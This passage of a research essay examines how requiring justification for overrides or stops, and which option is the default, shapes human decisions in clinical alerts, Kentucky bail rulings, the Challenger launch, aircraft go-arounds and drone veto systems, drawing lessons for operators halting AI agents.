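Many of the recorded reasons don't explain the override. Wright and colleagues found almost 85,000 overrides of interaction warnings with explanations that had nothing to do with interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Many sites used one menu for every type of warning, and one site's menu had 100 entries. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors also had to choose from a menu. They chose "physician approved override", which means only that the physician overrode the warning, 43% of the time, and "no overridden reason selected" 38% of the time. Of the 13,461 typed explanations, 68% were strings like "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

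Even a sensible reason may not describe what the doctor does next. According to Hussain and colleagues, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber's reason was "will monitor". In some overrides that Wright and colleagues studied, the doctor chose "defer to pharmacist", but the software did not necessarily tell the pharmacist.

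Most of the overrides in Riyadh were probably right, so they aren't good evidence that doctors are careless. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 and judged 79% of them appropriate. Nearly 80% of all the warnings were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several by combining tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin. On the wards, the software produced 323 warnings for every 100 medicines ordered. Doctors can't write three thoughtful explanations for every medicine they order, and most of these warnings didn't need one.

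The danger is that doctors will override the few warnings that matter. The Riyadh doctors overrode 49% of warnings about a newly recorded drug allergy, compared with 95% for duplicates, so they were still reading at least some of them. But the pharmacists judged only 43% of the sampled overrides of those allergy warnings to be appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies, in which the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%, depending heavily on the type of warning. A high override rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether the overrides were appropriate. A similar problem, approval fatigue, arises when AI agents ask their users for permission too often.

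Clinicians have typed nonsense such as "Gjgfh" into other boxes, so asking for free text is clearly not enough to get a real reason. They probably responded to the antibiotic prompt partly because they saw it rarely. In the year after the main antibiotic trial, its clinicians had 7,489 visits for the infections in question, or about 30 each, and the prompt would have appeared only at those where they tried to prescribe. The prompt was also nearly always right. And other people could read the reason in the patient's record, whereas Wright and colleagues note that other users often cannot see the reasons doctors give for dismissing a warning. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so we can only guess which matters most.

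### From a reason for prescribing to a reason for stopping

In all these cases, doctors were asked to justify prescribing the antibiotic, not withholding it. The insurance company's form instead asks for a justification for stopping. In the threshold model, the antibiotic prompt raises Jc and the halt form raises Js. These changes are symmetric in the model, but people may not respond to them symmetrically.

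Despite their differences, the antibiotic prompt and the halt form can both make people justify departing from the default. A patient gets no antibiotic unless the doctor orders one, and some agents act unless someone vetoes them. If people are deterred by having to justify doing something when they could have done nothing, the antibiotic result should carry over to the halt form.

Other differences make that less certain. The prompt came with good advice that the prescription was probably wrong. A blank halt form has no such advice, although an operator might infer from it that the company dislikes halts. The doctor also risked little by dropping the prescription, because a patient with a cold recovers without antibiotics. An operator who suspects that real customers' records are about to be lost has far more reason to fill in a form, though typing takes up some of her two minutes.

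The antibiotic trial doesn't show which halts a form would prevent, either. It measured prescribing in cases where antibiotics are rarely needed, so almost any reduction was an improvement. With a halt form, it matters whether the stops it prevents were necessary, and the Philadelphia trial is a reason not to assume that people will persist despite the form whenever a stop is necessary.

Some medical software asks for a reason when a doctor declines to act. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors turned the recommendation down 59.6% of the time, even though refusing required them to pick a reason from a menu. They most often said that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Because every doctor who refused had to pick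 a reason, we can't tell how many more would have refused without that requirement.

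## Kentucky judges and the reason for departing from a risk score

In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to give a reason when they set money bail for a defendant with a low or moderate risk score. They did not need a reason to let the defendant go home without paying. The law resembles the insurance company's halt form more closely than the antibiotic prompt does, because judges had to justify caution, whereas doctors were asked to justify acting. Jailing a defendant before trial, like halting an agent, can prevent harm or turn out to be needless.

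### A phone call about bail

At the time, an officer employed by the courts interviewed each newly arrested defendant and filled in a twelve-question checklist, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). A pending case added seven points, for example, and earlier misdemeanour convictions added two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk of skipping court or committing a new crime, 6 to 13 meant moderate risk and 14 to 24 meant high risk. Within a day of the arrest, the officer phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level, but not the points. The judge then decided in a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to get out of jail.

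The new law kept the checklist and specified what judges should do with the result. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, a court "shall order" a low-risk defendant released without paying. The same applied to moderate-risk defendants, but the court also had to consider conditions such as drug tests or satellite tracking. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

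Despite the word "shall" in the statute, judges could still require money bail. They only had to give the officer a reason, and a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024). The statute requires written reasons only when a court refuses a defendant the usual credit of $100 towards bail for each day in jail.

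The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been setting "lenient bail", Albright's term for release without a payment, in only 32% of cases. The recommendation covered scores below 14, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

### Two ways to isolate the effect

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. Her main method compares low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Lenient bail became more common in June 2011 only for the defendants the recommendation covered, which makes a general cause, such as a fall in crime or a shortage of jail beds, less likely. Albright estimates that the increase was between 10 and 15 percentage points across low and moderate scores.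 Her overall estimate is an increase of 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, a relative rise of about half.

Her other method looks only at defendants near the cut-off. Those with 13 points and those with 14 are almost equally risky, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation. The gap in lenient bail rates at the cut-off was then 13.7 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because officers described one defendant as "moderate" and the other as "high", and because defendants just above the cut-off more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Albright's estimate of the law's effect is therefore the increase in the gap, 7.6 percentage points, compared with a lenient bail rate of 16% among defendants with 14 points. This estimate is less precise because she had less than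 three months of data from before the law. In the abstract of a later version of her paper, the effect for these marginal cases is 30–40%, down from about 50% in the earlier version.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then, so part of the increase could come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To check, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label made a difference of 6.7 points there before the law and 8.3 points after it. This suggests that judges had already been consulting the levels in about 81% of cases. Allowing for the remaining cases lowers her estimate at the upper cut-off from 7.6 points to 6.2.

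Albright also looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had a risk score of zero, whom any judge would recognise as low risk without being told their risk level. Their rate of lenient bail also rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Who takes the blame for a release

If judges already knew the risk levels, it is not obvious why a recommendation based on those levels should change anything. Albright's answer is that it changed the blame. When a judge requires money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have behaved. When a judge requires no money and the defendant commits a violent crime, everybody can see the mistake. In her model, the judge compares two expected costs:

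cost of money bail = chance of detention × cost of detention

cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail with a probability of 60%, detention costs the judge 1 and misconduct would bring blame worth 5. The judge then requires money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 12%. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 3, that threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed. (The numbers are illustrative.)

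Albright calls this protection reputational cover. She told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Her paper also cites New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Going against a recommendation can expose officials to blame. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill six people, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

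McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, had already worked out a general theory of this kind. They treat a recommendation as a default action, which people find it costly to depart from. (This is a looser sense of "default", since a Kentucky judge had to decide every case.) In their model, a person who departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra loss, Δ. For the insurance company's operator, with a recommendation to let the agent continue, stopping becomes worthwhile when

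p > (C + Δ) / (H + C + Δ).

With H at 100, C at 5 and Δ at 10, she stops an action if she thinks it more than 13.0% likely to do harm. That is close to the 14.3% threshold for a form with a burden of 10. But she bears the burden of the form even when she is right to stop, whereas she suffers the extra loss Δ only when she is wrong. Even if Δ were 1,000, she would stop an action that she thought more than 91% likely to do harm. A form with a burden above 100 would keep her from stopping anything.

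McLaughlin and Spiess show that this extra loss can only make decisions worse by the designer's own standards, because people stop acting on information the algorithm lacks. In some situations it would be better to give no recommendation. They suggest that the algorithm make fewer of the recommendations people follow too readily, and make none when its prediction is uncertain. They assume, however, that the designer and the decision-maker otherwise want the same thing. In Kentucky, the legislature thought judges were too strict, and a push towards release could correct that.

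Albright did not measure blame, so her results support the reputational cover explanation but do not prove it. Judges may have been doing what the legislature wanted, especially since the statute said "shall". They may also have responded to having to give a reason. The recommendation and the duty to justify departing from it took effect on the same day and applied to the same defendants, so comparing those defendants with the high-risk group cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would require some judges who received the recommendation but did not have to give a reason, or who had to give a reason but received no recommendation.

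Having to give a reason was probably the weaker influence. It took a few seconds, and the judge gave the reason to a court employee who had no power over the judge's career. The Intercept reports that nobody oversees how judges use the scores and that ignoring them carries no penalty. Still, having to call a particular defendant a flight risk may make a judge consider whether it is true, and a small burden could matter in a decision that takes only minutes.

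In the threshold model, the duty to give a reason reduces stops by raising Js, while reputational cover reduces them by lowering the share of H that the judge expects to bear. So a company that drops its halt form could still discourage operators from stopping an agent if it tells them that the agent's plan is officially approved.

### Why most judges still required money

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the same reform as a disappointment. The median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, departing from the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, while others almost never did. The share of these defendants who were released before trial rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points.

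These figures are compatible with Albright's. An increase of 15 points from 31% brings the rate of lenient bail to about 46%, so judges were still requiring money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The median judge's 37% is lower, but a median gives a judge with a handful of cases the same weight as one with thousands. Stevenson and Doleac also do not say which years the 37% covers.

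Releases changed little for a different reason. Many defendants who have to post money manage to find it, which is why 63% were getting out when judges set lenient bail for only about a third. Some of the people the law spared from paying would have been released anyway, so it saved them money but did not shorten their time in jail.

The effect also faded. In the months after the law took effect, release without money bail rose by 13 points among all defendants, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they exclude most of this decline.

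Doctors went back to prescribing antibiotics after researchers removed the justification prompt. Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their earlier habits while the presumption of release was still law, and the Kentucky Revised Statutes have kept it in more recent wording. Judges may have begun reciting a stock reason without thinking, or they may have learned that the legislature's recommendation gave them little protection. None of these studies tested either explanation.

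Stevenson and Doleac give elections more weight. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but are unlikely to notice when a judge jails someone harmless. In New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk scores. The reform changed many other things too, so we can't tell how much the appointments mattered. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints and reappoints judges, a risk score was meant to identify the safest quarter of non-violent offenders and keep them out of prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted went from 34% to 33%. A recommendation can evidently leave decisions unchanged, and the legislature's backing may do little to reassure a judge who fears someone else's anger.

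Kentucky later removed judges from the release decision in some minor cases. According to Adams Attorneys, a law firm, defendants charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours are released automatically before their first court appearance if their scores are low enough. This programme changes the default, whereas the 2011 law changed only what a judge had to state.

### The same recommendation, followed unequally

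Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants received it about 10 percentage points more often. Albright estimates that the law raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between defendants with identical risk scores, so differences in scores do not explain it.

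Most of the racial gap in the law's effect came from differences in how judges responded to it. When Albright allowed each judge a separate response, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less. Albright suggests that recommendations may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places, though judges there may also differ in experience or in how competitive their re-election races are.

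Stevenson offered The Intercept another explanation, that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. If so, the same judge treated similar people differently. This may happen, but Albright's results suggest its role is limited, and she found a smaller effect for Black defendants at low scores as well as moderate ones. Whatever the cause, requiring judges to give a reason did little to make them consistent when almost any reason was acceptable.

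### Whether judges were right to depart

Getting judges to follow a recommendation more often improves their decisions only if the departures this prevents would have been mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges also saw a risk score and a recommendation. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being more lenient. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores.

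Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, so defendants whom one judge jailed resembled some whom another released. The researchers used the more lenient judges' cases to estimate the missing outcomes, and got similar results with several other methods.

In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

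The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides. They differed from the others in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

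These results do not show that people are equally bad at overruling AI agents. Judges deciding bail must predict how a stranger will behave, and a formula built on thousands of past cases has an advantage at that. But the insurance company's operator has looked at two of the doubtful records herself, so she has the kind of specific evidence that the better judges used well.

A burden on every override would have prevented many bad decisions in that city, but also the good ones made by the best judges. A cap on overrides would have the same drawback. Asking for a reason could in principle distinguish good overrides from bad ones, but a judge who gave too much weight to an out-of-state address might answer "flight risk." Asking what the judge knows that the score leaves out would be more useful, although Angelova and colleagues did not test whether this question improves decisions.

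## Stopping a shuttle launch and abandoning an aircraft landing

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason, but almost any reason was enough. A burden of proof is heavier, because the reason also has to convince someone. On 27 January 1986, engineers who wanted to postpone the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* faced a burden like that, and their own company overruled them. The shuttle exploded the next morning, and all seven people aboard died. Airline pilots who want to abandon a landing are in almost the opposite position. Under airline rules, they should do so whenever the approach fails certain tests, yet they land anyway about 97% of the time.

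### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber-like O-rings. If the first ring did not seal in time, hot gas could get past it (engineers called this blow-by), and only the second ring could then prevent a disaster. After a launch in January 1985, the engineers found blow-by in two joints, with the grease between the rings burned black. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, suspected that cold had stiffened the rings, which were at about 53°F (12°C) when that shuttle took off. Forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for *Challenger*'s launch.

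The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening's phone calls from testimony. In the first call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol raised its concerns with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters. One NASA manager understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and another did not. In a longer call that began at 8:45, the engineers went through their charts. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented their conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

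NASA's managers were unhappy with the recommendation. Someone on the line pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight with rings at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that it had been much worse on the cold flight, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, argued that the second ring would seal even if the first was slow. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. According to The Public's Radio, one engineer remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy later said people had taken the remark out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

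Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with a sketch and photographs, until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said that management had to decide, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund then agreed to the launch. When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Thiokol recommended going ahead. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials who made the final decision never heard the engineers' objections.

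### Proof that nobody could have given

Boisjoly told the commission that a colleague had summed up the meeting best by saying it was up to the engineers "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Usually the burden was reversed. NASA's procedure required contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready to fly, and Thiokol was used to defending its readiness. Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready" and that he did not notice the change until several days later.

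Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, made the same complaint in a 2026 interview with The Public's Radio. "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe," he said. The engineers could argue that cold greatly increased the risk, but NASA wanted them to show that the rings would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong about most of the seals, because five held even on the day of the accident.

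The engineers had little data to offer. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), in an analysis that Boisjoly co-wrote, explain that the engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Thompson had tested how quickly the O-ring material sprang back after he compressed it. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it lost contact for more than ten minutes. But the seals had held in four test firings on the ground with rings at 47°F to 50°F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at every earlier launch, along with much other information, and had received none of it.

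When evidence is this thin, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Suppose, for illustration, that the data supported an estimate of a 20% chance of a disastrous leak. If Thiokol had to show that the launch was at least 99% safe, NASA would have to postpone it. If Thiokol had to show that a leak was at least 90% likely, the launch would go ahead. The same is true of any estimate between 1% and 90%, and estimates based on little data will often fall in that range. The side that doesn't have to prove anything then gets its way and has little reason to collect data that might change the result.

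Mulloy's 24 earlier flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, all 24 would still have had a 29% chance of finishing safely. None of those flights had launched in weather nearly as cold, either.

A demand for proof is therefore different from a tedious form, which the insurance company's operator can always fill in if she is willing to spend the time. If her manager insists on proof that the agent is about to delete real customers, she can offer only two suspicious records out of 3,000. Those are a good reason to pause the deletion, but they prove nothing about the other 2,998.

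### Other explanations for the reversal

Some of those on the call did not think the burden had moved. Mulloy said he always probed the basis of a contractor's recommendation, and Hardy described the discussion as typical of many earlier ones. Russell himself once said the call had felt very much like an ordinary flight readiness review, according to a footnote in Robison and colleagues. Lund and Boisjoly gave their accounts after the disaster, when both had reason to remember NASA as asking for the impossible.

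If NASA did demand proof, the demand had no formal force. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation. The demand could affect the decision only by changing what Thiokol's managers believed they had to show.

Thiokol also had commercial reasons to give way. The Public's Radio reports that the company faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and that its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. But Mason testified that NASA's criticism had made little difference to him. He pointed to tests in which O-rings had still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of them.

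In her 1996 study of the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA had kept flying with a known fault because the fault had not yet caused a disaster, and that blow-by gradually came to seem normal. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Consistent with her account, the commission found that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, and that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. If Vaughan is right, anyone who wanted to stop a launch was already at a disadvantage months before the phone call.

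Robison and colleagues add that the engineers didn't really believe in a 53°F limit. They thought no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the cause of the blow-by, but in August 1985 NASA had decided to keep flying while engineers worked on a new design. Having lost that argument, they had to name a temperature, and 53°F was the coldest they had experience of. Naming a limit probably made their advice harder to accept. Waiting for warmer weather might have delayed the launch briefly, whereas a permanent limit of 53°F could, as Mulloy complained, have kept the shuttle on the ground until April.

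Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, blamed the engineers' charts. He argued that a single graph of O-ring damage against temperature, covering every flight, would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers did not have the temperatures for such a graph. They also say that Tufte confused air temperatures with ring temperatures and measured damage to the rings, when the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past them. Boisjoly, a co-author, was defending himself, and the paper accepts that the presentation could have been better. But even Tufte's graph would only have shown that damage increased as temperatures fell. It could not have proved that a ring would fail at 29°F, so it might not have satisfied the demand Russell describes.

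The commission put much of the blame on poor communication. It thought the officials in charge would have been "highly unlikely" to launch if they had known all the facts. NASA later changed its procedure so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, and investigators still found that organisational barriers had blocked safety information and stifled disagreement.

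### Landings that the rules say to abandon

An airliner coming in to land should have its wheels and flaps set and be on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, by a fixed height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet above the ground. If not, the approach is unstable. Most airlines then require a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and tries again, and nobody has to prove that the landing would end badly.

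In *Go Around Decision Making*, a presentation for the Flight Safety Foundation, Curtis brings together figures from Airbus and two other sources. They suggest that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only 3% or 4% of those end in a go-around. Of every 10,000 approaches, 400 would be unstable, and at the 3% rate, 12 of those crews would go around and 388 would land.

Most of those 388 landings end safely, so they are not missed stops, but they are much riskier than landings from a stable approach. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice from the British regulator, estimates that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. The most common are hard landings, landings too far along the runway, and tail strikes, in which the tail hits the ground. If 1 in 10,000 stable approaches led to such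 an event, a hundredfold increase would raise the rate to 1 in 100, and the other 99 unstable approaches would end without incident. A pilot could therefore continue unstable approaches for years without seeing a reason to stop.

Estimates of how many accidents go-arounds would prevent vary widely. Curtis multiplies the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of those that a go-around could have prevented (83%), and concludes that deciding to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents. This assumes every crew would have decided in time and climbed away safely. The British regulator cites older Flight Safety Foundation data in which unstable approaches were a factor in 66% of approach and landing accidents. Kaya, in *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method*, cites airline industry figures for 2012 to 2016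 in which the share was 16%.

Going around has risks of its own. About one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits or running short of fuel, according to a forum reported by FlightGlobal. If that rate held, getting the other 388 crews to go around would produce about 39 more such outcomes. Short-haul pilots go around only once or twice a year, and long-haul pilots once every two or three years. In training they have mostly practised it with one engine failed, but with all engines working the aircraft climbs faster and everything happens more quickly.

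### What the pilots remembered

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) describes an online survey of 2,340 pilots about why so few go around. The pilots described a recent unstable approach and what they had thought and felt before deciding whether to go around. About half had done both in the past five years, going around on some unstable approaches and landing from others. The researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots one kind of event to recall, so that differences in their answers were less likely to come from comparing cautious pilots with bold ones. The table compares their answers.

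| Pilots with experience of both | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing to land |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's policies (out of 6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for continuing | 50% | 45% |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Felt influenced by peer or professional pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
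| Felt afterwards that they had decided correctly (out of 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Few pilots worked for companies that punished go-arounds, and only about half said their company reprimanded pilots for continuing the landing. The foundation concluded that pilots had little incentive to follow the rule, which may help explain why go-arounds are rare in general. But pilots who recalled continuing gave much the same answers about reprimands as those who recalled going around, so reprimands don't explain why a pilot went around on one occasion and landed on another.

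FlightGlobal reported early findings that most pilots considered their company's criteria for abandoning a landing unrealistic, yet average agreement with company policies was well above the middle of the scale. Pilots may accept the policy in general while setting their own limits lower. Many airlines set the limit at 1,000 feet, but pilots asked about hypothetical landings thought that an aircraft should be on the right path by roughly 800 feet and that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet.

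The clearest difference was in how dangerous the approach had seemed. Curtis reports that psychological factors such as this predicted the decision with 86% accuracy, compared with about 60% for either the state of the aircraft or outside conditions such as the weather. But the pilots were recalling decisions whose outcomes they already knew. A pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less frightening than it was, and one who went around may remember good reasons for doing so. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it determined only which event the pilots recalled, not what they had decided in the cockpit.

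Other people in the cockpit also seemed to influence the decision. Among pilots who recalled a go-around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who recalled continuing. Pilots who continued were also more likely to say that the cockpit's authority structure had made them reluctant to call for a go-around.

A separate survey of 128 airline managers suggests that many did not know how often their pilots broke the go-around policy. Those who guessed the industry's compliance rate put it at 20% on average, about seven times the true figure. More than a third did not agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the policy. Few of the invited managers completed the survey, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that those who did were more concerned about the problem than most.

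### Finishing what one has begun

A tendency to continue a plan already under way explains these landings better than omission bias does, because landing an aircraft takes at least as much action as climbing away. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, reviews research on this tendency. Pilots may continue because they have already put effort into the approach, they have nearly finished, or switching to a new task is itself demanding.

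In one research project's computer model, a pilot switches tasks only when the new task is more important than the current one by some minimum amount. The pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. He notices the failure but keeps watching the storm until the engine problem becomes urgent enough to exceed that minimum. The minimum acts much like the burden of justifying a stop in the threshold model, though nobody asks the pilot for a reason.

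In an experiment that Singh describes, participants fought simulated fires and sometimes had to choose between finishing one and leaving it for a more urgent one. They were more likely to stay the nearer they were to finishing. This tendency weakened on later attempts, which suggests that practice helps. Singh's review is inconsistent about time pressure, reporting in one place that tight limits greatly increased the tendency to stay and in another that time pressure alone had no significant effect.

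An approach comes near the end of a flight, so the urge to finish may be particularly strong when the crew has to decide whether to land. The insurance company's operator may feel a similar urge if the agent has almost finished cleaning up the records when it announces the doubtful deletion.

### Removing blame, and what else airlines have tried

Aviation specialists have long argued that airlines should never punish a pilot for going around. Donoghue (2012), in *The Rare Go-Around*, thought this should be obvious. The survey suggests that most airlines already don't punish pilots for it. Nobody knows what the go-around rate would be if they did, so the policy may well be doing some good. But even without the threat of a reprimand, crews continue almost all unstable approaches.

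A promise not to blame the pilot doesn't remove the other reasons to avoid going around. As Donoghue points out, the flight will be late and burn more fuel, air traffic controllers will have to fit it in again, and the passengers may be frightened. Thiokol's managers also had a contract and a large customer to worry about, so they might have reversed their recommendation even if NASA had never asked for proof. A burden of proof can prevent people from stopping something dangerous, but removing that burden may not be enough to make them stop it.

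Blajev and Curtis think the most effective single measure could be alarms that detect an unstable approach and warn the crew. They also want airlines to set targets for compliance and to follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. Pilots would then have to explain why they continued, but would still be willing to report honestly.

Another proposal, from Blajev and Curtis, is to have the pilot who is monitoring the approach make certain calls on every approach. In many cockpits, that pilot speaks up only if something is wrong, so silence can mean that all is well, that he has missed the problem, or that he is afraid to contradict the captain. When a call is required every time, calling the approach unstable takes no more effort than calling it stable. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a column in an aviation magazine, gives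 an example in which the monitoring pilot calls "500 feet, unstable" and the other answers "go-around".

The foundation and the British regulator disagree about how strict the criteria should be. Blajev and Curtis would loosen them to exclude approaches with very little risk, hoping that pilots would take the remaining rules more seriously. For instance, a crew that normally had to touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway might agree beforehand to allow ten if the runway was long and dry. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that a lower height limit in good weather may lead to more rushed approaches.

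The regulator also wants crews to continue an unstable approach only if they can identify a specific hazard that would make going around more dangerous, such as a fault in the aircraft. Schedule pressure and unease about the manoeuvre are not acceptable reasons. In the threshold model, putting the burden of justification on continuing could lead to many needless stops, but this rule applies only to the roughly 4% of approaches that are unstable. The notice also asks airlines to give pilots more practice at going around with all engines working and from different heights, which should make each go-around safer.

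There is little sign so far that any of this has worked. AIN still reports that 3% to 5% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, although it doesn't say which years the figure covers. The British regulator reports that the number of unstable approaches continued to landing is rising, but it gives no totals, so part of the increase could come from more flights or better reporting. Neither source shows how many airlines adopted the foundation's proposals or compares those airlines with others.

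A much higher rate may be possible. A couple of airlines told the foundation privately that their crews went around after nearly every unstable approach, but Blajev and Curtis do not explain how the airlines did this. FlightGlobal reports that navy pilots in the 1970s treated every approach as a go-around unless everything looked right shortly before landing, which meant they needed a reason to land.

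## Drone operators who approve an action or veto it in time

Management by consent and management by exception both give a drone operator the authority to prevent a shot after the software has chosen a target, but their defaults are opposite. If she is busy with another drone and doesn't respond, the software holds fire under management by consent and shoots under management by exception.

In 1978, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and from level 2 to level 4 the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5, management by consent, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 the computer acts without waiting, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

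### Four drones and a 30-second veto

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared level 6 with three lower levels at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had 12 participants, three at each level, and most were trainee or serving military officers. After at least 90 minutes of practice, each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences, in two 30-minute sessions. Each session had about 19 targets, each with its own firing deadline. Events forced the operator to change the plan 7 times in one session and 13 times in the other.

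| Version | Level | What the computer did | If the operator did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule as text | No shot |
| Passive | 2 | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | No shot |
| Active | 4 | Also predicted busy periods and suggested postponing targets | No shot |
| Super active | 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons | The drone fired after a warning of up to 30 seconds |

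Drones spent the least time waiting for their operator's attention under management by exception. The overall score added points for destroyed targets and deducted points for mistakes, and management by exception scored clearly higher than only the active version, and only in the busier session. With three people per version, the experiment could have detected only very large differences.

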